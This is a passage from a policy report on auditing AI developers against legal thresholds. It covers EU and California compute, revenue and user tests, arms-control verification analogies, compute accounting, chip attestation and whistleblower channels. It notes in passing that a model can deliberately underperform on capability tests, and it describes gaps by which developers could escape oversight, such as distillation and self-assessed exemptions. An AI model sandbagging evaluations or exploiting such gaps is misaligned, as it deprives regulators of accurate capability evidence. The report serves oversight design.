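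Merging is simpler. If a developer averages the weights of two separately trained models that took 0.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP each, the merged model's total is 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which exceeds the threshold even though averaging takes almost no compute. If both models started from the same training run, it seems natural to count that run once, but the guidelines don't address this.

In the EU, a company that modifies another company's model normally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the original is a systemic-risk model and the company can't find or estimate its training compute, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A company that exceeds the threshold with a systemic-risk model must notify the Commission itself.

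The Commission admits that few modifications may currently be that large. If the original model used 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a customer could train it further on dangerous laboratory data with 10²² FLOP, a thousandth of the amount that would trigger the rule. That training might greatly change what the model can do in biology. Auditors should therefore keep customer-trained versions in their coverage tables even when the law doesn't treat the customer as a provider.

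California's definition is harder to apply to such a customer. The computing total for a frontier model includes the original training run, but a frontier developer is someone who has "used, or intends to use" enough computing to meet the threshold. This most naturally means that a company making a small change to someone else's model doesn't become a frontier developer.

### Notifying the European Commission

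A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing 10²⁵ FLOP or learning that it will. The Commission expects providers to estimate the total before the main training run begins, so the deadline can fall before the run starts. If the developer in the worked example settles on a plan at 40% utilisation on March 1, it has until March 15 to notify the Commission, even if training won't start until May.

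If the developer plans for 35%, it doesn't have to notify anyone yet, but it has to track its actual and expected use throughout the model's life. If the chips run faster than planned, the two-week period begins when the developer can see that the total will exceed the threshold.

The notification must give the estimate to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and explain how the provider reached it, including any approximations. Only providers that place themselves above the threshold submit this evidence, so one that wrongly estimates its model at 0.91 × 10²⁵ FLOP sends nothing. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, though, a provider's technical documentation must cover the computing it used, and the EU AI Office can ask to see it. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the office has so far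 worked mainly through technical discussions with companies.

A provider whose model is above the threshold can argue in its notification that the model should be exempt, but it bears the burden of proof. Its best argument is usually that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones, and the Commission wants actual or forecast benchmark results to support this. The Commission also strongly advises providers to describe anything else that affects capability, such as the model's architecture, training data and expected tools. Promising good safeguards won't secure an exemption, because in the Commission's view a model with safeguards still has risks that someone must keep assessing.

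The Commission then decides whether the provider has "manifestly" called the presumption into question. It considers how far the compute exceeds the threshold, so a provider has a better chance with a model at 1.04 × 10²⁵ than with one at 10²⁶. It also compares the model with the most advanced models at the time, so an argument that would have failed in 2024 might succeed now.

While the Commission decides, the provider has to meet all the duties for systemic-risk models. If the Commission rejects the provider's case, those duties apply from the moment the model met the threshold. If it accepts the case, they end when it informs the provider of the decision. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially or if its information proves seriously incomplete or wrong.

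At this stage the check is of capability rather than compute, so it has all the difficulties of testing whether a model is below a threshold. A provider that notifies before training can offer only a forecast of the model's capability, and it benefits if that forecast is low. The Commission could reduce this problem by comparing the forecast with test results once the model is trained, and reopening its decision if the model does much better than forecast.

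### Capable models that compute thresholds miss

Compute thresholds are most likely to miss models made by distillation, in which a developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher". The EU counts the compute used to generate private training data toward the student's total, but not the compute used to train the teacher.

For example, a teacher model with 500 billion parameters, trained with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, might generate five trillion tokens for a student with 20 billion parameters. Generating them takes 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and training the student on ten trillion tokens, including those five, takes another 1.2 × 10²⁴. The student's official total is 6.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the 10²⁵ threshold even though the student depends on a teacher trained with five times that threshold. A student usually remains weaker than its teacher overall, but it could match the teacher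 on a narrow skill that the developer chose to pass on.

Training compute also excludes the compute a model uses after release. In the UK hacking test, a larger token budget improved performance without further training. A model's training compute can stay at 0.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP while its users improve its performance by using more compute on each task or building a better harness.

Better training methods let developers reach the same ability with less computing, so a fixed compute threshold becomes less suitable each year. Digital Magazin raises the concern that an efficient model below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP could be more dangerous than an inefficient one just above it. Llama 3 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, used nearly four times the threshold and so remains above it, although newer models have long since overtaken it.

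Rules based on size may not cover specialised models, however large they are. The EU's rules cover general-purpose models, and the Commission gives a large model that can only transcribe speech as an example of one they exclude. The same reasoning would seem to exclude a model that only designs proteins. SB 53 also covers only models designed for general use, so a threshold for biological risk needs some other way to cover specialised tools.

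As a partial remedy, the European Commission can designate a model below 10²⁵ FLOP as having systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above that threshold, either on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of scientists. But someone must notice the model first, and a distilled model that its developer hasn't released could go unnoticed for a long time.

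### Compute as a first filter

These gaps are a strong argument against treating a low compute figure as proof that a model is safe, but a weaker one against using compute to decide which models to examine first. Regulators can't run months of capability tests on every model, and developers of small models need an easy way to know that most rules don't apply to them. Training compute lets both sort the obvious cases quickly. For example, a training run of 10²³ FLOP is a hundred times below the EU's systemic-risk threshold, so no reasonable dispute about utilisation could put it above that threshold.

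Training compute is also harder to understate than a benchmark score. A model can deliberately underperform on a capability test, or its developer can make little effort to elicit its best performance, but neither can reduce the number of operations already used in training. To deceive an auditor about compute, the developer has to misreport records that the auditor can compare with each other.

A compute threshold works best when regulators can exempt harmless models above it and designate dangerous ones below it, as the EU's can. California has no equivalent way to cover an individual dangerous model trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Its legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or models that are behind the frontier, may pose catastrophic risks in future, and that new legislation may then be needed. Lowering the threshold would cover more of these models,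 but also many harmless ones.

### Checking revenue

Companies already keep accounts of their revenue for investors, lenders and tax authorities, and financial auditors often examine these accounts. It is obvious whether the largest developers meet a revenue threshold. Disputes are more likely over a fast-growing newcomer or a small laboratory with a large owner.

SB 53 adds a developer's gross revenue to that of its affiliates, meaning companies that control the developer, that it controls, or that have the same controlling owner. An auditor therefore has to start with the ownership structure. A laboratory with no sales can still exceed the revenue threshold if a large corporation controls it, but a minority investor's revenue doesn't count unless the investor has control.

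The accounting method can matter too. Suppose a developer takes in $450 million and its subsidiary $80 million, of which $40 million comes from sales to the parent. Adding the two gives $530 million. Group accounts normally exclude sales between the group's own companies, which leaves $490 million. SB 53 doesn't specify how to audit the figure, so the state would have to decide which total to use.

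The law also uses revenue from the preceding calendar year. If a start-up earns $100 million in 2026 and $2 billion in 2027, it won't become a "large frontier developer" until January 2028, however capable its models are in the meantime. A start-up with billions from investors but no product may not qualify at all. It would still be a frontier developer if it trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, but it wouldn't have to publish a safety framework.

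### Counting business users

To check the EU's threshold of 10,000 business users, an auditor needs the provider's customer records, and often those of the cloud companies that resell its model. The auditor can match a sample of accounts to company registrations, tax numbers and payments to confirm that they belong to real businesses in the EU. The auditor also has to decide whether a firm with 500 staff accounts counts as one user or 500. Counting firms rather than accounts seems to better fit the purpose of measuring how many businesses rely on the model.

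Combining a provider's customer list with a reseller's can change whether the total reaches the threshold. If a provider has 9,400 business customers and a reseller has 1,500, of which 600 also buy directly from the provider, the total is 10,300. The provider's own list is accurate, but its count is below the threshold. The reseller may not want to share its customers' names with a supplier that competes with it, but an auditor could match the two lists without showing either company the other's.

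A provider doesn't have to tell the European Commission when it reaches 10,000 business users. Under the Commission's guidelines, only passing the compute threshold, or modifying a systemic-risk model heavily enough, currently triggers a notification. The Commission would have to ask for the customer figures or learn of them from someone else. For models that anyone can download, there may be no customer list, and download counts don't distinguish businesses from individuals or show how many firms run copies of the same file.

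## How arms control looks for what was not declared

A developer can accurately report the compute of every training run it declares and still leave a run out. Arms inspectors have worked on this problem for decades, and they distinguish a correct declaration, in which everything is accurate, from a complete one, which omits nothing that belongs in it.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks whether countries keep their promises to use nuclear material peacefully. In its safeguards glossary, the IAEA (2022) sets three objectives for countries whose agreements cover all their nuclear material. Each has a rough equivalent for an AI company:

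| What nuclear inspectors try to detect | Equivalent question about an AI company |
|---|---|
| Declared material diverted from declared sites | Did computing time reported for one purpose go to another? |
| Undeclared production at declared sites | Did a declared data centre train a model that isn't on the company's list? |
| Undeclared material or activities anywhere in the country | Does the company have chips or models it didn't mention? |

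Inspectors can pursue the first two objectives by visiting the sites on a list, but for the third they need information from other sources.

### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted inspections, and for years inspectors there concentrated on material at declared facilities. According to the Arms Control Association's *The IAEA’s State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences*, confidence in this method ended in 1991, when Iraq's undeclared nuclear activities came to light.

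The discovery followed the Gulf War, when the UN Security Council required Iraq to declare its weapons-usable nuclear material and related facilities. Iraq's first two declarations were deficient, according to a British statement in the IAEA's 1991 records. A third, in July, disclosed programmes for converting and enriching uranium. By then, inspectors had gone to an army barracks that other governments had identified from overhead images, and Iraq had obstructed them.

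According to an IAEA account of the first inspections, inspectors started with years of press speculation about secret work but no hard information. The little else anyone knew came from national governments.

Iraq also had a plan that ordinary inspections would probably have caught. Its officials later described a crash programme to recover highly enriched uranium from reactor fuel that inspectors were already counting. They aimed to finish the first part by April 1991, but air raids stopped the work in January. The IAEA judged that this violation would have been "readily detectable". The agency was assessing its own system, but its judgement is plausible because inspectors knew how much fuel there should be and where to look for it. They had no such information about the undeclared programme.

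### What the Additional Protocol added

Between 1991 and 1993, the IAEA's governing bodies reaffirmed that inspectors had the right and obligation to check for undeclared material. Existing agreements already covered these checks, but inspectors needed better means of doing them. The agency began Programme 93+2, which led to the Model Additional Protocol in May 1997. The IAEA says one aim was to let inspectors check whether declarations were complete while they continued to check whether they were correct.

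A country that brings the protocol into force gives inspectors more information and access to more places. For example, it has to report on its uranium mines and ore-processing plants, which the older rules largely left out. It also has to report some material that had been exempt from inspection and the location of certain waste. Inspectors can then compare one part of the nuclear industry with another. If mines produce much more uranium than the fuel plants and exporters receive, the country has to explain the difference.

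Inspectors also look for physical traces by wiping surfaces with cotton cloths, from which laboratories analyse particles about a thousandth of a millimetre across. If a site supposedly handles only natural uranium, a particle of highly enriched uranium needs an explanation. These traces are evidence of past activity that doesn't depend on paperwork.

Since a separate change in 1992, countries have had to send design information about a new facility as soon as they decide to build it or authorise its construction. Previously, they sent it 180 days before nuclear material entered the facility. Inspectors can now treat an undeclared building site as a problem without waiting for evidence that anything happened inside. An AI regulator could similarly ask developers to declare large clusters of chips when they order them.

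By June 2025, 144 of the 191 countries with safeguards agreements had additional protocols in force, according to the IAEA. But the extra access these protocols give inspectors doesn't quickly lead to a finding that a country has declared everything. For 2024, the IAEA considered 137 countries with both a comprehensive agreement and an additional protocol, and concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use in 75 of them. For 61 others, it could draw that conclusion only about declared material. The narrower conclusion is not an accusation against those countries. In a 2026 statement to the agency's board, the EU said the evaluation was still continuing for 63 countries.

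AI auditors could likewise issue two different conclusions. The first would state that the declared models and training runs were as described, and the second that the auditor found no sign of undeclared ones. An auditor new to a company should expect to issue only the first conclusion for some time.

### How many declared items to check

Inspectors seldom have time to measure every container, so they check a random sample. They first decide how much missing material would matter, and divide this by the amount in each item to get *d*, the number of items someone would have to falsify. If there are *N* items and inspectors check *n* of them, each falsified item has a chance of about 1 − *n*/*N* of escaping the sample. The chance that all *d* escape is about (1 − *n*/*N*)ᵈ. Setting this equal to *b*, the chance of failure that inspectors are willing to accept, gives

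*n* = *N*(1 − *b*^(1/*d*))

Inspectors round the result up. With 200 items, 10 of them defective and an accepted 10% chance of missing them all:

*n* = 200 × (1 − 0.1^(1/10)) = 200 × 0.2057 = 41.1

They therefore check 42 items. The formula is approximate and slightly overstates the number needed, which in this case is 41 by exact calculation. *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation* finds that the exact number is never more than three items lower than the approximate one in any case relevant to safeguards.

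The number of defects matters a great deal. Here are the sample sizes for the same 200 items and the same 10% chance of failure:

| Defective items | Items to check |
|---|---|
| 1 | 180 |
| 5 | 74 |
| 10 | 42 |
| 20 | 22 |

An IAEA manual (1982) applies the formula to two kinds of nuclear stock. A fuel factory has 12,000 items, each holding 20 kilograms of uranium. Removing 1,500 kilograms would mean falsifying 75 items, so inspectors who accept a 5% chance of missing this need to check 470 items, or about 4%. Another plant has 360 items of powder, each holding 0.375 kilograms of plutonium. The amount that matters there is 8 kilograms, and inspectors have to check 48 items, or 13%.

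The manual also shows that the method still works when the missing material comes from several parts of a plant. Its example divides one factory's stock into seven groups and spreads a loss of 1,500 kilograms among them in three different ways. The chance of failing to detect the loss in a single affected group was as high as 90%, but the chance of failing to detect it in any group stayed below 5%. An AI auditor could likewise plan a separate sample for each data centre and still know the overall chance of detection.

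The difficulty with AI records is that *d* may be small. If hiding a large training run would require ten false entries among 200, checking 42 is enough. If one false entry could hide it, the auditor has to check 180 and might as well check them all. The formula also assumes that an inspector recognises any false item they check. An auditor may spot a job that never took place but overlook one whose reported utilisation is three percentage points too low. Nuclear inspectors deal with this by dividing the sample among several measuring methods, some quick and some precise.

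Checking a larger sample of declared items gives better evidence that the declaration is correct, but not that it is complete, because the sample can't include an undeclared item. Suppose a company has 201 training runs and declares 200. An auditor who checks all 200 will find every false entry but will not find the undeclared run.

### Chemical plants that governments declare but inspectors don't visit

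Treaties with thresholds also have to decide where checking begins. The Chemical Weapons Convention covers some chemicals that industry uses in large quantities but that could also contribute to weapons. One is phosgene, which armies used in the First World War and manufacturers now use to make plastics. The treaty lists these chemicals in its Schedule 3. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* sets one tonnage for declaring a plant site and a higher one for routine inspection:

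| Schedule 3 production in a year | Declared | Open to routine inspection |
|---|---|---|
| 30 tonnes or less | No | No |
| More than 30, up to 200 tonnes | Yes | No |
| More than 200 tonnes | Yes | Yes |

A site that makes 100 tonnes therefore has to file a declaration, but inspectors don't routinely visit to check it. Setting the threshold for declaration below the one for inspection lets inspectors know about many plants while they spend their time on the largest. But whether a plant qualifies for inspection depends on the same declaration that the inspection is supposed to check. If a plant makes 250 tonnes and its owner reports 150, the plant drops out of the pool that inspectors choose from.

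Governments also have to report how much of each chemical they import and export, country by country. The treaty's staff can use these reports to check whether declarations are complete without visiting a site. If one country reports selling 500 tonnes to a neighbour that reports buying 300, at least one declaration needs correcting. A regulator could compare a chip manufacturer's sales with AI companies' declared purchases in the same way.

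The treaty's staff choose sites for inspection at random, giving some weight to geography and to what they know about each site. No site receives more than two routine inspections a year. For this category and a related one combined, a country's yearly total can't exceed three plus 5% of the number of its declared sites, with a maximum of 20. A country with 100 such sites could receive up to eight inspections a year, and one with 400 could receive up to 20. If all 400 were eligible, each would be inspected once every 20 years on average.

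Countries get at least 120 hours' notice of an inspection, which lasts no more than 24 hours unless both sides agree to extend it. The inspectors check the declaration and also look for more dangerous chemicals, but their scope is narrow. The UK government (2016) tells chemical companies that the aim is essentially to verify that the site's declaration is accurate and its activities are consistent with the treaty.

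In principle, Article IX of the treaty covers all of these gaps. It lets one member request a challenge inspection of a suspected site in another member's territory, whether or not the site was declared, and the limit of two visits a year doesn't apply. But requesting one means making an accusation, so a government needs some evidence and must be willing to damage relations with the country it accuses. Inspectors can therefore use this right only in a crisis, which makes it a poor substitute for regular visits.

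AI laws with two thresholds leave a similar band of companies between them, such as the developers in California that pass the compute threshold but not the revenue threshold. A regulator could inspect a few companies in such a band at random each year, so that none could be sure its declaration would go unchecked.

### Measuring nuclear tests below the limit

The Soviet Union and the United States agreed in 1974 not to test nuclear weapons underground with a yield above 150 kilotons, equivalent to 150,000 tonnes of TNT. Under the *Treaty on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests* (1974), usually known as the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, each side would use its own monitoring equipment to check the other. Neither country ratified it for many years, but according to the Federation of American Scientists, both announced in 1976 that they would observe the limit.

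The United States and the Soviet Union could both detect large nuclear explosions with seismometers, but they had trouble measuring the size of the explosions precisely. In the 1980s the US government said that some Soviet tests had probably exceeded the agreed limit. Many seismologists thought its estimates were too high, because the rock under the main Soviet site, in Kazakhstan, carried seismic waves better than the rock under Nevada. An explosion in Kazakhstan would therefore look larger than the same explosion in Nevada.

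Small errors in seismic magnitude lead to large errors in yield. If magnitude rises by 0.75 for each tenfold increase in yield, an error of 0.1 in magnitude changes the estimated yield by a factor of 10^(0.1/0.75), or about 1.36. A 150-kiloton test could then appear anywhere from 110 to 204 kilotons. The two sides disagreed about how to convert seismometer readings into yields, so better seismometers wouldn't have settled the dispute.

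They settled it by measuring at the test sites. In 1988, each side measured an explosion at the other's site. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation credits the success of these Joint Verification Experiments with leading to the treaty's ratification in December 1990. A new protocol agreed that year gave each side three main rights:

- For tests with a planned yield above 35 kilotons, it could inspect the site and confirm the data it had received.
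- Above 50 kilotons, it could measure the shock wave directly, using sensors in a hole near the explosive.
- Above 50 kilotons, it could also record the seismic waves at agreed stations inside the other country.

A side that measured the shock wave at a test gave up the separate right to inspect it.

These rights begin well below the limit, at 23% and 33% of 150 kilotons, whereas routine chemical inspections begin well above the threshold for declaration. Starting low makes sense when checks depend on planned size, because an explosion or a training run can turn out larger than intended. An AI regulator that followed this example for the EU's compute threshold would start checking declared runs at about a third of 10²⁵ FLOP.

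The protocol also covers the case where one side declares few large tests. In each of the first five years, if a country held fewer than two tests above 50 kilotons, the other could measure the shock wave at two of the largest tests it did hold. These measurements also helped each side interpret its own seismic readings. When one side planned an unusually arranged explosion, the other could require a standard "reference test" for comparison.

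AI auditors could use reference runs for the same purpose. They would observe one training run closely, with full logs, while recording the data centre's electricity use from outside. They could then make better estimates for other runs where they had only the electricity readings.

### Accounting for all of a company's chips

Nuclear inspectors also do something like a stock check. They take the amount of material at the start of a period, add what arrived, subtract what left, and compare the result with the amount measured at the end. They call the difference "material unaccounted for". It is rarely zero, because every measurement has some error. Inspectors therefore calculate how large a difference those errors could produce, and if the actual difference is much larger, they look for another cause.

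Compute accounting applies this method to chips. An auditor works out how many chip-hours a company had in a year and subtracts every use it declared. Take a company with 100,000 chips. Over 365 days they provide 876 million chip-hours, and the company's records might account for them like this:

| Use | Share | Chip-hours (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Declared training runs | 55% | 481.8 |
| Serving customers | 30% | 262.8 |
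| Smaller experiments | 8% | 70.1 |
| Repairs and recorded idle time | 4% | 35.0 |
| Unexplained | 3% | 26.3 |

Three per cent looks like a good result. But if each chip has a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and would run at 40% utilisation, the unexplained hours could hold

26.28 × 10⁶ × 3,600 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

That is nearly four times the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP and about as much as Meta used to train Llama 3 405B, but still below the American threshold of 10²⁶. To rule out an undeclared run of 10²⁵ FLOP on these chips, the auditor would have to bring the unexplained share below 0.8%. For a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, a share below 7.9% would be enough.

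These percentages shrink as companies grow. With a million chips, the unexplained share would have to be below 0.08% to rule out a run of 10²⁵ FLOP. Nuclear inspectors have the same problem at very large plants, where a small percentage error in the accounts is a large amount of material.

The 3% is an estimate. If its standard deviation is one percentage point, the true figure is probably between 1% and 5%, enough for a run of between 1.3 × 10²⁵ and 6.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and errors in the records are unlikely to explain the whole gap. If the standard deviation is two points, the range is zero to 7%, and errors could explain all of it. The auditor then couldn't accuse the company of anything, but couldn't rule out a run of 8.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP either. The report should give the upper figure along with the 3%, because the audit could have missed a run of that size.

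An unexplained gap is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove there was a hidden run, because crashed jobs, faulty logging and experiments that staff forgot to label also leave chip-hours unaccounted for. The auditor would find out which machines the missing hours belong to and compare those machines' logs with electricity and network records.

The reconciliation also depends on the figure of 100,000 chips. If the company has another 20,000 that it didn't declare, the table can balance and still omit a sixth of its computing. Purchase invoices, manufacturers' delivery records and contracts with cloud companies can help confirm the total. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) treats locating AI chips and verifying the use of known chips as separate problems.

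### Checking what the chips did

Compute accounting starts from a company's own records of what each chip was doing. Auditors can test those records in several ways, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) covers most of them. It groups verification into six layers. Some rely on features built into chips, some on separate equipment and some on people. If the layers are independent, a flaw in one won't necessarily defeat the others.

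The most direct method is to repeat part of a training run. Developers save checkpoints as they train, so an auditor can continue training from one checkpoint with the recorded data and code, then see whether the result matches the next checkpoint. The match won't be perfect, because chips can add numbers in a different order and round them differently, so the two sides need to agree beforehand on how much difference to allow.

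The sampling formula gives the number of segments an auditor needs to repeat. Suppose a run has 200 segments of equal length, and the auditor wants a 90% chance of catching a record in which at least 10 are false. Repeating 42 segments is enough, but this takes 21% as much computing as the original run, which is far too much for most audits. If the auditor only needs to catch a record with 40 false segments, repeating 12 is enough, or 6% of the run. Repeating segments only tests whether a declared run took place as described.

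Hardware attestation could give auditors evidence about more of the work. A chip holds a secret key that nobody can read, and uses it to sign a statement about what it ran. The auditor checks the signature with a matching public key from the manufacturer. A valid signature shows that the statement came from that chip and that nobody has altered it since. The statement could record which program ran, for how long, and a hash of the resulting model. It could also link a capability test score to the exact weights that produced it. *Mechanisms to Verify* includes the authenticity of model evaluations among its main goals.

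The auditor then has to trust the manufacturer, the design of the chip and the software that prepares the statement. Chips without suitable features can't produce certificates, so a company with several generations of hardware might not have certificates for all of its chips. Some current AI chips can prove to a customer which software they are running. Their makers designed that feature to protect customers' data, but a regulator would need it to account for all of the chip's work.

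Separate devices could cover chips that lack these features. Some could monitor the cables between chips, because chips training a large model together exchange huge amounts of data in a regular pattern, unlike chips answering customers' questions. Others could be analog sensors, which measure physical quantities such as electrical power. If the records show 3,000 chips idle for a month and each would draw a kilowatt at full load, an extra three megawatts on the meter would contradict the records. Power readings can't identify the model, but they don't depend on the company's software.

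### Short-notice inspection and whistleblowers

An inspector who visits a data centre can count the machines, check serial numbers against invoices and see whether the monitoring devices are still in place. The 120 hours' notice that chemical plants receive would be long for checking what the chips are running, because operators can switch them to another job in minutes. To find out what the chips were doing last week, an inspector needs records that nobody could have changed since. Short notice is more useful for physical checks, such as comparing the number of chips in a building with the number declared.

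Inspections and sensors help little if nobody knows where to look. Information that governments passed on from outside the inspection system helped reveal Iraq's hidden programme. For an AI company, the most likely source of such information is an employee, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* has an appendix on whistleblower programmes. An engineer may know about an undeclared research model and can report it without special access to hardware.

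A report from one employee can be mistaken or malicious, so it should prompt an inquiry rather than count as proof. The employee could help by giving details that an auditor can check against the compute accounts, such as the dates of a training run or the name of the cluster. The report must also reach someone with the authority to act. Apollo's contract with OpenAI would be a poor route for such a report because it requires OpenAI to approve staff contacts in advance.

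A lack of whistleblowers is weak evidence that nothing is hidden. Staff may have nothing to report, but they may also be unaware of a project that only a few colleagues work on, or be afraid of losing their jobs. An auditor can't tell which explanation is right from silence alone, but can at least find out whether employees know the reporting channel exists and believe it is safe.

### How ready the methods are

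The methods differ greatly in what someone has to set up first:

| Method | What it can help establish | What has to exist first |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower channel | That an undeclared model or site exists | Legal protection, and a body able to act on reports |
| Compute accounting | The largest run that the declared chips could have hidden | Full records of chips and their uses |
| Repeating part of a run | That a declared run took place as described | Saved checkpoints, data and code, and suitable chips |
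| Network and power monitoring | What kind of work the chips were doing | Devices that both sides trust |
| Signed certificates | Which program ran on which chip | Chips with secure features, and agreed software |

With existing technology, a government could set up a whistleblower channel, and an auditor with enough access could start compute accounting. The other two methods need equipment that both resists tampering by the company and keeps the company's secrets from the inspector. A device good enough for a cooperative company may not satisfy a rival government.

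The highest assurance level that Brundage and colleagues propose depends on equipment like this. They want governments, donors and AI companies to fund research on making the top two levels practical and affordable. They also want the leading companies to start pilots early, because auditors will discover some problems only by trying the methods at a working company.

*Mechanisms to Verify* considers which mechanisms an agreement would need early, and whether highly capable AI could make some of them ineffective. Timing matters because some preparations are slow. If regulators want certificates from chips made in 2030, manufacturers need to know the requirements years before. Regulators also can't reconstruct training logs that nobody saved, so a duty to save them is worth having before any agreement uses them.

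### Where the comparison with arms control fails

AI training leaves fewer traces than nuclear work. A particle of enriched uranium can remain on a wall for years, but swabbing chips after a training run reveals nothing. The evidence is in logs, saved files and electricity bills, most of which the company controls. Governments can also detect a nuclear test without asking permission, because its seismic waves cross borders. They can see a large data centre and some of its power supply from outside, but not the model it is training.

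People can also copy a model. A careful stock check can show that 8 kilograms of plutonium are missing from a store, but a company whose weights are stolen still has them. Compute accounting can't show how many copies exist or who is using them, and a thief needs far fewer chips to run a model than its developer needed to train it.

A nuclear inspector who accounts for plutonium is tracking a material that every plutonium bomb requires. Accounting for a company's chips rules out large undeclared training runs on them, but a model's abilities depend on much more than compute. The distilled student in the earlier example needed only 6.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so even the company with 3% of its chip-hours unexplained could have trained six such models in those hours. Compute accounting can help an auditor find models that are missing from the coverage table, but someone still has to test whether those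 models reach a capability threshold.

The parties also differ. Treaties bind governments, which have intelligence agencies to watch one another and can retaliate if they catch a violation. An AI company's closest observers are its competitors, who would want to see its training methods for commercial advantage. Inspectors would see more commercially valuable material in a data centre's logs than in a warehouse of sealed containers.

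Nuclear inspectors also have more time to notice undeclared work than AI auditors do. Building an enrichment plant takes years, while a developer with enough chips can finish a large training run in a month or two. Annual declarations like those for chemical plants would arrive after the model was already in use.

Finally, the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls as training methods improve. Inspectors still plan their plutonium samples around 8 kilograms, as they did in 1982, because the physics of a bomb hasn't changed. But if the compute needed halves in a year, the company with 100,000 chips would have to halve its unexplained share, from 0.8% to 0.4%, to give the same assurance.

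## What laws and voluntary codes require to be checked

An AI auditor's rights can come from a law, a code the developer has signed, or only a contract. None of the EU or American laws in force in December 2026 requires routine outside testing of models. Most of them require developers to assess their own models and report the results to the public or a regulator.

| Instrument | Position in December 2026 | What an outsider checks |
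|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force, with fines possible since August | The EU AI Office may test the model |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary | Evaluators test the model, with two exemptions |
| California, SB 53 | In force | Nothing required |
| New York, RAISE Act | Starts January 1, 2027 | Nothing required |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Starts January 1, 2027, with audits from 2028 | Whether the company followed the law and its own framework |
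| California, SB 813 and AB 1405 | Signed in September | Whatever a company volunteers for |
| White House accord | Signed in September, voluntary | "Safety practices", without further detail |
| Federal FRONTIER Act | Bill, not passed | Compliance with the framework and, at the largest companies, whether protections are adequate |

### The EU AI Act

Article 55 of the AI Act requires the provider of a model with systemic risk to evaluate it with up-to-date methods, but the Act lets the provider run the evaluation itself. The evaluation must include adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave.

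The EU AI Office supervises this work for the Commission. Under Article 91, it can request documents and other information. If these aren't enough to judge compliance, or if the office is investigating a serious risk across the EU, it can evaluate the model under Article 92. It can ask for access to the model, including its source code, through a programming interface or other technical means, and outside experts can test the model on its behalf. Under Article 93, the Commission can then tell the provider to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

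Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has also been able to fine these providers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same limit applies to a company that refuses access to its model or gives incorrect or misleading answers to a request. A developer that intentionally or negligently gives the office the wrong answer about whether its model is below a threshold could therefore be fined for the answer itself.

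Enforcement so far has mostly consisted of technical discussions with companies, and the Commission doesn't appear to have announced any fine under these powers. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The Act covers models on the EU market much better than models that stay inside a company. It exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. A provider preparing a model for sale still has to consider risks that arise during development. But the office would probably struggle to demand access to a research model that its developer never intends to sell or build into a product.

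### The Code of Practice and its exemptions

The EU AI Act recommends third-party evaluators but doesn't require them, according to NPR, so companies can rely on internal testers. The Code of Practice does require independent assessments in some situations, according to *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025). This requirement applies only to companies that sign the code, which is a voluntary way of showing compliance with the Act. Meta declined to sign in 2025.

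For each systemic risk, signatories must let qualified independent evaluators, as well as their own staff, test the model. The evaluators need expertise in the risk, experience of testing models and good information security. Signatories must give them adequate access, information and time, and the code gives 20 business days as an example of enough time for most tests. After release, signatories must also give outside evaluators free access to the model's most capable version, its written reasoning where available, and the version with the fewest safeguards. An auditor making the bounding argument would want much the same access.

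The first exemption covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, usually one that has already been through a full assessment. The company has to satisfy three conditions for the risk in question:

- It can foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause harm.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error.
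- It knows of no difference in the models' design, abilities, tendencies, tools or safeguards that could be expected to raise the risk.

Comparing a new model with a known one is a sensible way to avoid retesting a slightly smaller copy. But the company makes the comparison itself, using quick tests that can miss a narrow skill, such as Claude Haiku 5.5's ability with RNA.

Small differences could also add up. If a company treats one percentage point as negligible and uses each exempt model as the reference for the next, the fifth exempt model could score five points above the last one that outsiders tested. The AI Office could prevent this by asking companies to compare every exempt model with the last externally tested one.

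The second exemption applies when a company searches early and still can't find qualified evaluators. It then has to account for the added uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. The shortage of evaluators weakens the rule because companies can go without outside tests for the risks that the fewest people know how to examine.

The Commission can fine companies for breaching the Act, but it doesn't fine them for breaking the code itself. A signatory that ignores the code still loses its easiest way of showing that it complies with the Act.

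### California and New York

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but doesn't require anyone outside the company to check that they do. When developers release a new or substantially modified model, they must also publish a report summarizing their risk assessments and any involvement by outside evaluators. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, they must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models.

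These summaries give California officials information about models the public can't see, which is more than most laws provide, but they are the company's own account. If a company never assessed its research model, it has nothing to summarise, and the state gets no access to test the model itself. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but would first need evidence, perhaps from an employee, whom the law protects when reporting dangers.

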